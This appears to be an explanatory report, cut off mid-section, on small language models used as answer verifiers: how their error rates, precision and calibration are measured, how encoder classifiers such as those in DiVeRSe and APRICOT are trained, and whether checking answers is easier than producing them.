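# Small language models as answer verifiers, and the errors of larger models that they miss

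## What an answer verifier is and how its accuracy is measured

An answer verifier is a model that judges whether an answer from another model, the generator, is correct. In the notation of *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the generator turns a problem x into a response r, and the verifier turns the pair (x, r) into a 1 for acceptance or a 0 for rejection. Many verifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1, and the system's operator picks the threshold above which an answer passes.

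Verifiers are often much smaller than the models they check, largely to save computation. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for verifiers, that a verifier that writes out its reasoning can use about as much computation as the generator spent on the answer. A small verifier is usually also weaker, meaning that it solves fewer of the problems in question than the generator does. The central questions about such verifiers are which of a larger model's errors they miss, what the consequences are, and whether anything can reduce those misses.

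### Where verifiers are used

The simplest use of an answer verifier is to grade answers to a benchmark, which may contain thousands of questions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *xVerify*, a family of small verifiers, for this purpose, because reasoning models write long texts in which the final answer is hard to find, and word it in ways that simple matching programs fail to recognise.

Systems also use verifiers to choose among answers. In best-of-N, the generator samples N answers to one question and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest. In rejection sampling, the generator samples answers until the verifier accepts one. Majority vote, which returns the most frequent of the sampled answers, is a natural baseline for these methods because it needs no verifier. When there is only one answer, the system can withhold it or send it to a person if the verifier gives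 it a low score.

Verifiers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the generator samples several responses to a problem, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*, observe that a common algorithm for this training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. The same verifier can be used for both training and evaluation. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same kinds of verifier, including a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters, to supply training rewards and mark the final evaluation. The researchers had two judges from other model families re-mark some of the answers in case the Llama judge made systematic errors.

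### What the verifier has to go on

How hard the job is depends heavily on what the verifier receives besides the question and the answer.

A verifier may receive a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with. It then only has to recognise whether two expressions are equivalent, without solving the problem. Simple programs can fail even at this. A string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Sometimes equivalence depends on the problem. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact computation but may be equivalent in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

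A verifier may instead receive a document and have to say whether it supports a claim. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which is to decide "only using the facts in the document". The verifier should therefore accept any claim that the document supports, even a false one, and reject a true claim that the document does not support. The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used it to test *GauntletScore*, their company's fact-checking system.

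A verifier may also receive no reference answer or other help, and have to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. This is usual when a system answers new questions from users, since nobody has reference answers for those. Yan and colleagues tested the same models with and without reference answers, on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, where guessing gives 50%. Without them, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 92.0% to 74.4%. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 235 billion, fell less, from 93.8% to 80.2%. Accuracy measured with reference answers is therefore a poor guide to how the same verifier would do without them.

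Verifiers also differ in what they judge. An outcome verifier checks whether the final answer is right, while a process verifier checks each step of the reasoning. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of verifier designs, points out that outcome verifiers are easier to train because labelling each step takes a great deal of human work. The choice changes what counts as an error. If a solution reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, an outcome verifier should accept it and a process verifier should reject it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, tests how well verifiers judge each step, judge whole responses, and find the first faulty step.

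### Scores and written verdicts

An encoder classifier is a model, such as DeBERTa, that reads a whole text at once and outputs a score without writing anything. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The oldest of the designs in between attaches a classifier's output to a large language model.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, set the two ways of producing a score side by side. The classifier computes one number z from the problem and the solution and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

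score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training raises the score for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The generative verifier first writes a critique, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word after the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Since each critique can contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 critiques and averaged the probabilities.

One of their examples shows how writing out the reasoning can help. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes three streaming services, two of which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for bundling. The solution treated $10 as the price of the pair, so it counted $8 for them instead of $16 and gave the saving as $42 instead of $34. The classifier, in this case a language model with a scoring output, rated the solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle, found the discrepancy,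 and rated the solution 0.0015. They chose the example to make a point, though, and the extra text adds time and expense to every answer.

Since September 2026, a further type has blurred the distinction. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced a commercial model that takes text and a question and returns probabilities. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, called such systems decision models and complained that they give no reason for their number, not even an unreliable one. Encoder classifiers give no reasons either, but they need training for a fixed set of labels, whereas a decision model takes a new task from a written prompt, as Li and Wagle (2026) explain in *LLM-as-Jev*. The architectures also overlap, since *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters, among the decision models.

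### Counting the two kinds of error

A verifier can reject a correct answer, or it can accept a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. Two rates describe how often it avoids these mistakes:

TPR = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

TNR = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers

In this report, a "positive" is an answer that the verifier accepts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR), or catch rate, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The false positive rate, 1 − TNR, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a detected failure as a positive, so its true positive rate is a catch rate.

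Neither rate shows whether the missed errors are random or all of one kind. A verifier with a catch rate of 80% might miss a random fifth of wrong answers, or it might catch everything except one particular kind of mistake, which it always accepts. The second pattern is a blind spot. Running the verifier several times and averaging the results can remove chance errors, but not a blind spot.

Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on the generator. If p is the generator's accuracy, then

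accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·TNR

The better the generator, the more raw accuracy favours a verifier that accepts every answer. If 95% of the answers are correct, such a verifier scores 95% but detects no errors. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 detects four out of five errors, yet scores only 89.5%.

A surplus of wrong answers distorts accuracy the other way. The harder version of the benchmark by Yan and colleagues contains 291 correct answers and 709 wrong ones, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it, and Qwen3-8B scored exactly 70.9%. Zhao and colleagues report that exact string matching scored 70.8% on the same set but only 50.6% on the balanced version, which is roughly what a program that rejects nearly everything would score.

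Balanced accuracy removes the dependence on p by giving both rates equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Some researchers rescale the measure so that such a verifier scores zero. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of AI agents, reports TPR + TNR − 100 in percentage points, which is known in statistics as Youden's index.

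Balanced accuracy can still hide a large gap between how often a verifier accepts correct answers and how often it catches wrong ones. On LLM-AggreFact, Hobbs and Hinson found that two commercial decision models each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy near 78%. A checker with the two rates swapped would have the same balanced accuracy but let through a third as many unsupported claims. *Hard2Verify* therefore adds the harmonic mean of the two rates, which drops when one of them is low and falls to zero for a verifier that accepts everything. The harmonic mean would also be the same for both checkers, so only the separate rates can distinguish them.

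### How far to trust an accepted answer

People who use a verifier mostly want to know something else: given that it accepted an answer, how likely is the answer to be right? That is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

A verifier's precision is the number of correct answers it accepts divided by the total number it accepts. If a generator produces 1,000 answers and half are correct, a verifier with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.8 accepts 450 of the 500 correct answers and 100 of the 500 wrong ones. Its precision is 450 out of 550, or about 82%.

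Precision is more sensitive here to the TNR than to the TPR. Raising the TNR from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts precision to 90%, while raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 83%. Precision also depends on how often the generator is right. With the original TPR of 0.9 and TNR of 0.8, and a generator that is right 20% of the time, precision is 53%, so an accepted answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. We cannot assume that the TPR and TNR stay the same when p changes, because a stronger generator may also make errors that are harder to catch.

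In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's own accuracy. In the example it is 32 points. They argue that if the generator keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain is the most that this kind of filtering can add to accuracy. They tested this on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted gains matched the measured ones more closely as the number of attempts grew.

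When a verifier is used for grading, the denominator of the formula is the score it gives the generator. The example verifier would give a score of 55% to a generator that is right 50% of the time, and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time. It overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, which narrows the gap between them. Shen and colleagues correct such scores by estimating the judge's error rates from a small set of answers labelled by people.

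### Measuring the scores themselves

TPR, TNR and precision all depend on where the threshold sits. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = P(score of a correct answer > score of a wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Benchmarks for reward models often use a close relative, comparing a better and a worse answer to the same question. The distinction matters for best-of-N. A verifier that merely gives high scores to easy questions and low scores to hard ones can earn a respectable AUROC across a whole test set and still be useless for choosing among several answers to one question.

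Calibration is how closely a verifier's stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If a verifier is well calibrated, about three quarters of the answers it rates at 0.75 are correct. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) contains a clear case of overconfidence, though the model was choosing answers rather than checking someone else's. When the decision model Clef Flash gave its choice a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, the average probability was 0.747, but 83 of the 129 answers (64%) were correct.

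A verifier can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every correct answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, its AUROC is perfect, but its probabilities don't show how likely each answer is to be correct. Two common measures detect this problem. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between average probability and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Li and Wagle measured expected calibration error for two untrained Qwen models that they used as decision models on the same 231 questions. It was about 6 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 28 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which would make a threshold such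 as 90% nearly meaningless on the smaller model.

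## How a small classifier is trained to judge a larger model's answers

An encoder classifier learns to judge a generator's answers by training on examples labelled right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers this way on school maths problems in 2021, and most later work follows the same procedure. The papers on DiVeRSe (2022) and APRICOT (2024), two systems built on the encoder DeBERTa, describe it in unusual detail. The generators these systems checked are long out of date, but the experiments still matter because they show what a small classifier learns from its training, which is not always how to check an answer.

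### Collecting and labelling answers

The developers start with questions whose answers they know. They give the generator each question, sometimes many times, and store the responses. Each response gets a label y, which is 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the basic design, they use the known answers only for labelling, and the finished classifier receives just the question and the response.

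A short program can label most numerical answers, but free text is harder to label. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, the paper that introduced APRICOT, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) counted a response as correct if it contained the known answer word for word or overlapped with it enough in wording. Under that rule, a response that mentions the right person only to rule them out would count as correct.

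More recent projects often use a large language model to label the answers. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, had Qwen3.5-27B compare each answer with a reference under three differently worded prompts. They kept only the answers that received the same verdict all three times. Blind re-marking by hand matched 98 of 100 labels. Discarding the disputed answers makes the labels cleaner but also removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

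### DeBERTa and the output head

DeBERTa is a family of encoders from Microsoft. Its representation of each word draws on the words before and after it, while a language model that generates text can use only the words before.

Both systems use DeBERTaV3. Its developers first trained it on general text with a task called replaced-token detection, in which a smaller network replaces some words in a passage with plausible alternatives and DeBERTaV3 has to identify the replacements. The original DeBERTa was trained to fill in missing words. According to *DeBERTaV3* (2021), changing the task raised accuracy by 2.5 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. DeBERTaV3 kept the original's "disentangled attention", which uses separate vectors for a word's content and position.

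The large version of DeBERTa-v3 has 304 million parameters in 24 layers, plus 131 million in the table that stores its vocabulary, according to Microsoft. The total, 435 million, is about 1/400 of the 175 billion in GPT-3, one of the models whose answers it checked in DiVeRSe. In Keras' *DebertaV3Backbone*, a widely used implementation, the question and response together can be at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default.

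To turn the encoder into a verifier, the developers add a small output head. The encoder places a special marker at the front of the text and computes a vector h for it, which serves as a summary of the whole. The head turns this vector into a single number:

z = w · h + b

The formula given earlier then squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1. In the large DeBERTaV3, h contains 1,024 numbers, so a head of this form has only 1,025 parameters. Nearly all the work falls to the encoder, and training usually adjusts both together to reduce this loss:

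loss = −[y · log(score) + (1 − y) · log(1 − score)]

The loss is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong. A wrong answer that it scores at 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it scores at 0.99 adds 4.6.

This procedure gives the classifier no explanation of why an answer is wrong. Training rewards it for using any feature of the text that helps predict whether an answer in the examples is correct, including a sound calculation, hesitant wording, or a subject that the generator handles well. The encoder also cannot write out a calculation to check it.

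### DiVeRSe: choosing among a hundred solutions

In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) built DiVeRSe to improve the answers of three OpenAI models. These were davinci (the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3) and the later text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, whose sizes OpenAI did not disclose. For each task, they used 1,000 questions with known answers to train the verifier. They wrote five prompts per question, each with different worked examples, and sampled 20 solutions from each prompt, for a total of 100 per question. They then fine-tuned the large version of DeBERTaV3 to predict whether a solution leads to the correct answer.

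DiVeRSe combines the verifier's scores with a vote. Let x be the question, zᵢ the reasoning in solution i, yᵢ its final answer and f the verifier's score. The system returns the answer y with the largest total:

total(y) = Σ f(x, zᵢ, yᵢ), summed over all solutions i with yᵢ = y

If every solution had the same score, the weighted vote would be an ordinary majority vote. The scores matter most when the vote is close. In one problem, Raymond has 40 jewels, Aaron has 5 more than half of Raymond's, and Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron. Siobhan therefore has 23 jewels, and 32 of the sampled solutions gave that answer. Another 33 answered 20, at least one of them because it gave Aaron 2 extra jewels instead of 5. A majority vote returned 20, while the weighted vote returned 23.

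A single label for a whole solution treats every step of a wrong solution as equally wrong. Li and colleagues therefore added labels for individual steps, which they derived without human marking by comparing each step of a wrong solution with the steps of correct solutions to the same problem. If a step's result appeared in none of the correct solutions, they labeled that step and every later one wrong. For example, if the correct solutions calculate 7, 9 and 18, a wrong solution that calculates 7, 9 and 8 gets two steps labeled correct and one labeled wrong. For tasks without numbers, they used another small encoder to check whether two steps meant the same thing. The training loss became L₀ + α · L₁, where L₀ is the loss for whole solutions, L₁ is the loss for steps, and α is a weight between 0 and 0.3.

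The step labels made little difference to accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they raised the weighted vote's accuracy from 30.6% to 30.9% for davinci and from 68.9% to 70.2% for text-davinci-002, but lowered it from 82.3% to 81.5% for code-davinci-002. The step scores can still help to locate a mistake. In a problem about reselling magic cards, one solution did not subtract what the seller had paid for them. Its three correct steps scored between 64% and 72%, and its incorrect last step scored 40.5%. But the whole solution scored 62.3%, so a verifier that accepted everything above 50% would have accepted it. DiVeRSe avoided the error only because a correct solution scored 91.2%.

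Labels based on final answers have another weakness, since faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck. This seems to be rare in GSM8K. For each of 100 problems, Li and colleagues had annotators check three solutions by code-davinci-002 that all reached the right answer. The annotators found no wrong steps. These were probably among the easier problems, though, and a lucky right answer is more likely when the only options are yes and no.

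### How the verifier compared with a majority vote

Li and colleagues also tested the verifier without the vote, by returning the solution with the highest score, which is best-of-N with N = 100. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The single answer is the one the generator gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Weighted vote |
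|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 8.7 | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 37.1 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 55.3 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With the weakest generator, the verifier beat the majority vote by 5.7 points. Its lead shrank to 1.4 points with text-davinci-002, and with code-davinci-002 it fell 14.1 points behind the vote, though it still beat the single answer by 10.6 points. Weighting the vote by the verifier's scores improved on the plain vote with all three generators, so the scores contained information that the vote lacked.

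Majority voting succeeds when the correct answer is the most common one, which happens more often with a better generator. A verifier of constant quality could therefore fall behind the vote as the generator improves, so the comparison doesn't establish that the small verifier could no longer judge the strongest generator's answers.

The single answer is a somewhat fairer baseline. Compared with it, the verifier removed about 20% of davinci's errors, 41% of text-davinci-002's and 24% of code-davinci-002's, while the vote removed 14%, 38% and 55%. The verifier's share rose from the weakest generator to the middle one, then clearly fell for the strongest.

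The drop has several possible explanations. Code-davinci-002 may have made errors that were harder to detect. Picking the top score out of 100 is also risky, because a single wrong solution with a very high score can determine the answer, whereas a vote reduces its influence. Li and colleagues also do not say whether they trained a separate verifier for each of the three generators. If they used one for all three, it may have suited some better than others.

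The results were very different on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles in which a short story mentions some relatives and the model has to work out how two of them are related. With code-davinci-002, the verifier alone reached 95.9% accuracy, against 43.8% for the majority vote, and the gap was about as large with the other two generators. Single answers from all three generators were right only about a third of the time, so the most common answer was often wrong.

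The form of the solutions probably helped the verifier as well. Li and colleagues generated the worked examples in the prompts from a template, with lines such as "Roy is the husband of Mary," and there were only 18 possible relationships. A classifier trained on 1,000 such puzzles could plausibly learn how relationships combine, for instance that the son of someone's husband is that person's son. If so, the small verifier was better than the generator at solving these puzzles, and its success is little evidence of how well a weaker verifier can judge a stronger generator's answers.

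### APRICOT: predicting whether to trust a single answer

APRICOT is designed for systems that have only one answer and must decide how far to trust it. Ulmer and colleagues wanted a method that works when developers can see only the generator's text, as with many commercial models. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 on questions paired with answers from two generators, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna v1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For training, they used 12,000 general knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They also used CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, which the researchers supplied to the generator.

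What sets APRICOT apart is its training target. The usual target is the label of the individual answer, 1 or 0. Ulmer and colleagues instead grouped similar questions and used the generator's accuracy on each group. A sentence-embedding model turned every question into a vector, and a clustering algorithm collected nearby vectors into clusters of at least three. The loss for each answer was the squared difference between the classifier's prediction and the accuracy of its cluster:

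loss = (predicted confidence − share of correct answers in the question's cluster)²

One cluster contained three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the generator answered two correctly, the target for all three answers, including the wrong one, would be 0.67. The target therefore measures how well the generator does on a type of question, and only indirectly whether a particular answer is right.

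The clustered targets were meant to improve calibration, and they did. For Vicuna on TriviaQA, expected calibration error was 0.09 with clustered targets and 0.16 with individual labels. For GPT-3.5 on CoQA, the figures were 0.02 and 0.13. Part of the difference may come from how Ulmer and colleagues trained the version with individual labels, weighting correct and wrong answers to count equally, which tends to push predicted probabilities away from the true rates. The ranking of answers changed less. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, but by at most 0.02 in the other three cases.

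With clustered targets, the classifier's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.83 for Vicuna's answers and 0.72 for GPT-3.5's. Vicuna answered 58% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 85%. On CoQA, the classifier did almost equally well with both, at 0.82 and 0.81. A small classifier may lack the facts to catch a stronger generator's trivia errors, but need fewer facts when the answers come from a passage. However, the generators were closer in accuracy on CoQA, at 44% and 55%, which could also explain the smaller gap. Two generators and two datasets are too few to distinguish these explanations.

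The generator's own token probabilities are a useful comparison because they require no extra computation where developers can see them. Used as a score on TriviaQA, they gave an AUROC of 0.79 for Vicuna and 0.69 for GPT-3.5, a few points below the trained classifier. On CoQA, the classifier led by 11 to 13 points.

### How much of the skill comes from the question alone

Ulmer and colleagues also trained versions of the classifier that never received the generator's answer. Such a version cannot check anything. It can only estimate how likely the generator is to get that sort of question right. Yet its AUROC was well above the 0.5 of guessing:

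| Generator and dataset | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.72 | 0.82 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, giving the classifier the answer as well as the question raised its score by 0.01, which is less than the standard error of either score. By this measure, the classifier's only detectable skill was predicting which questions were hard for GPT-3.5. In the other three cases, seeing the answer clearly helped, but the question alone still accounted for more than half of the classifier's improvement over guessing.

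Written-out reasoning didn't help the classifier check answers either. When the researchers asked Vicuna to think step by step and gave the classifier the output, AUROC fell to 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on CoQA. But they limited Vicuna's responses to 50 tokens, so the reasoning may often have been incomplete.

The clustered targets could have exaggerated the role of the question, since they reward the classifier for predicting the difficulty of a whole group. But a newer experiment with ordinary labels produced a similar pattern. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects. AUROC was 0.735 with the question alone, 0.810 with the letter of the chosen answer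 added, and 0.857 with the full response.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the last increase to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and just "4". Phrasing may be part of the reason, but the full responses averaged 198 tokens and often contained explanations or calculations, so the model also had more material to check.

A good estimate of a question's difficulty is useful when a system sends doubtful answers to a person, because hard questions produce more errors. It doesn't help in choosing among several answers to one question, since the difficulty is the same for all of them. A classifier that relies heavily on difficulty will also tend to accept wrong answers to questions that look easy and reject right answers to questions that look hard.

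### New questions and new generators

A classifier that has learned which questions a generator tends to get wrong, or what its wrong answers look like, may fail when the questions or the generator change. Ulmer and colleagues listed this as a limitation of APRICOT but did not test it. Later experiments tested it, and the results were mixed.

Xiao and colleagues found that a classifier can still work well on answers from generators it was not trained on. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on the MMLU answers of eight generators and then applied it to two others. For Phi-3-mini, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a model trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's answers. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the general model reached 0.877 and the specific one 0.876. Different generators tend to make more errors on some of the same subjects, which helps explain why the classifier also works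 on new generators.

Changing the dataset made the model's results worse by a larger amount, but mainly affected its probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU-trained model to TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.896 was as good as that of a model trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other model. Recalibrating the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. The model therefore still ranked the answers well, but its developers would have needed a new threshold.

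A much smaller encoder, the 110-million-parameter e5-base, performed far worse when Liu and colleagues trained it to judge answers by Qwen3.5-9B. The training questions came from three datasets that require combining several facts, and the tests included three datasets of simpler questions absent from its training. In the main comparison, the generator and the classifier both received passages with relevant information. Liu and colleagues also trained a much cruder classifier that only counts words, gives rare ones more weight and adds up the evidence. For a third comparison, they used a detector that uses the generator's internal activations. The table gives AUROC.

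| Classifier | Familiar datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| e5-base encoder | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| Generator's internal activations | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

The encoder scored very well on the datasets it was trained on, but counting words did just as well, which suggests that a high score there required little understanding of the answers. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the encoder's scores fell much of the way to chance, far below those of the word counts. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the training datasets and learned links between the form of an answer and its correctness that don't hold elsewhere. Without passages, its scores fell less, from 0.831 on the training datasets to 0.771 and 0.765 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

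The passages may have been misleading. On Natural Questions, they reduced the generator's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and 45.1% of its wrong answers were copied from the passage. A classifier that had learned to trust answers found in the passage would accept many of these. The detector based on the generator's internal activations performed much better, but outside users of a commercial model don't have access to those activations.

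These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of model size. Qwen3-8B is more than 70 times as large as e5-base, but Xiao and colleagues also trained it on answers from eight generators instead of one. The experiments do show that a classifier's score on held-out questions from its training datasets is weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

### Encoder verifiers in 2025 and 2026

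Encoders have improved since DeBERTaV3, most obviously in how much text they can process. The ModernBERT models in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) have about 150 or 350 million parameters and accept 8,192 tokens, 16 times DeBERTaV3's default. The longer limit matters for checking current generators. Some of the maths responses that Xiao and colleagues collected ran to more than 1,000 tokens, so a 512-token encoder would have had to judge them from only part of the text. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), published in November, still uses the old training task, replaced-token detection, to train encoders that need only 31 million parameters.

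Developers now use encoder verifiers mostly for narrower jobs than DiVeRSe's. Some check claims against a document, and others imitate the combined verdict of several larger verifiers, as in the system Weaver. Encoders can also serve as reward models, which score responses on quality, not only correctness. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that encoders with 400 million parameters could compete with models more than 175 times larger at picking the better response in tests of reasoning and safety. The encoders did worse on ordinary conversation, and no single model the researchers trained performed well in every domain.

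Small classifiers are also commonly used to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. *COIN* (2025) used an existing DeBERTa model, without further training, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper counted an answer as correct if the answer and the reference each followed from the other.

The most thorough recent example is BERT-as-a-Judge, an encoder with 210 million parameters that receives the question, the generator's answer and a reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained it on about a million examples, with answers from 36 generators of up to 70 billion parameters. A large language model supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with them 97.5% of the time. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and the classifier takes about a fifth of a second to judge an answer on a laptop processor.

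The classifier's verdicts matched the labels for 98.5% of answers to MMLU and 93.7% of answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. This was about as good as Qwen3-14B, a generative verifier almost 70 times larger. It did less well when the answer had to come from a passage, scoring 88.2% on both CoQA and DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. It scored 92.5% on the competition problems of AIME 2025, but most of those answers were wrong, so a judge could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Two other automatic judges apparently did so and reached 85.3%, and a simple pattern-matching program reached 91.6%.

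When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left a family of models out of the training data, the classifier's accuracy on that family's answers usually changed by less than a percentage point. On multiple-choice questions answered by the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, it fell from 98.1% to 98.0%. Maths answers from one family, Ministral, were harder to judge whether or not the training data included that family. Accuracy on them was between 81% and 87%, compared with an average of about 94% across all the models.

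A further test helps explain this stability. When the researchers trained the classifier without the question, its accuracy stayed at 93.9% in maths and slipped from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice questions. It fell noticeably only on questions about passages, from 89.2% to 84.2%. With a reference answer, the classifier mostly compares two pieces of text and hardly needs the question. APRICOT had no reference answer, and when it judged GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, it hardly used GPT-3.5's answers.

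## The case that a small verifier is enough

A small verifier could be a poor problem solver and still catch most of a larger model's errors. The argument combines three claims: that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, that a verifier only has to separate one model's good answers from its bad ones, and that small models take little enough compute to check every answer.

### Checking can be easier than solving

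Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. In 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number that is the product of two large primes. It is the largest number anyone has factored in a well-known series of challenges, according to *New RSA number factored*. Factoring the 250-digit number in the series took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, as UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* reports. But checking Lu's answer takes a single division, Scientific American points out, and the person checking needn't know how to factor. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI: an unreliable generator can still be useful if its answers are far easier to check than to produce.

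Like factoring, some everyday tasks are much harder to do than to check, but this isn't true of all tasks. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples of both kinds. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve, but the finished grid is quick to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet works takes years longer than proposing it.

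The essay also describes a large website as easy to check, because any user can see whether it works. That is true only of visible faults, and a user can't see whether the site leaks passwords. Showing that a program is sound means considering every case, although one failure is enough to show that it is faulty.

Professional work seems to fall in between. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares this with the 404 minutes that experts need to do the tasks themselves, which means that review takes 27% as long as the work. It also notes that the original calculation assumes perfect review.

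Answers to school maths problems are harder to check than factorisations, which a verifier can check by multiplying the factors. If the answer to a word problem is that Siobhan has 23 jewels, the number alone doesn't show whether it is correct. Without a reference answer, a verifier has to follow the working and notice any mistake, which for a short problem is nearly as much work as solving it.

Language models can learn to check answers that they cannot produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are generally hard to find, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows an existing connection. On new networks, the model scored the valid route above an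 invalid one 99.3% of the time, but it never generated a valid route itself. However, the researchers constructed the invalid routes, so the model did not have to detect the plausible mistakes of a capable solver.

*Hard2Verify* has a more realistic example. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 solutions to olympiad-style problems, and only 4 were entirely correct. Its balanced accuracy was 78% when it judged whole solutions written by itself and two other leading models. But Claude Sonnet 4 was a leading model at the time, so the result is weak evidence about small verifiers.

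### Learning one generator's mistakes

A classifier may not need to follow the working at all if one generator's mistakes have features that it can learn to recognise.

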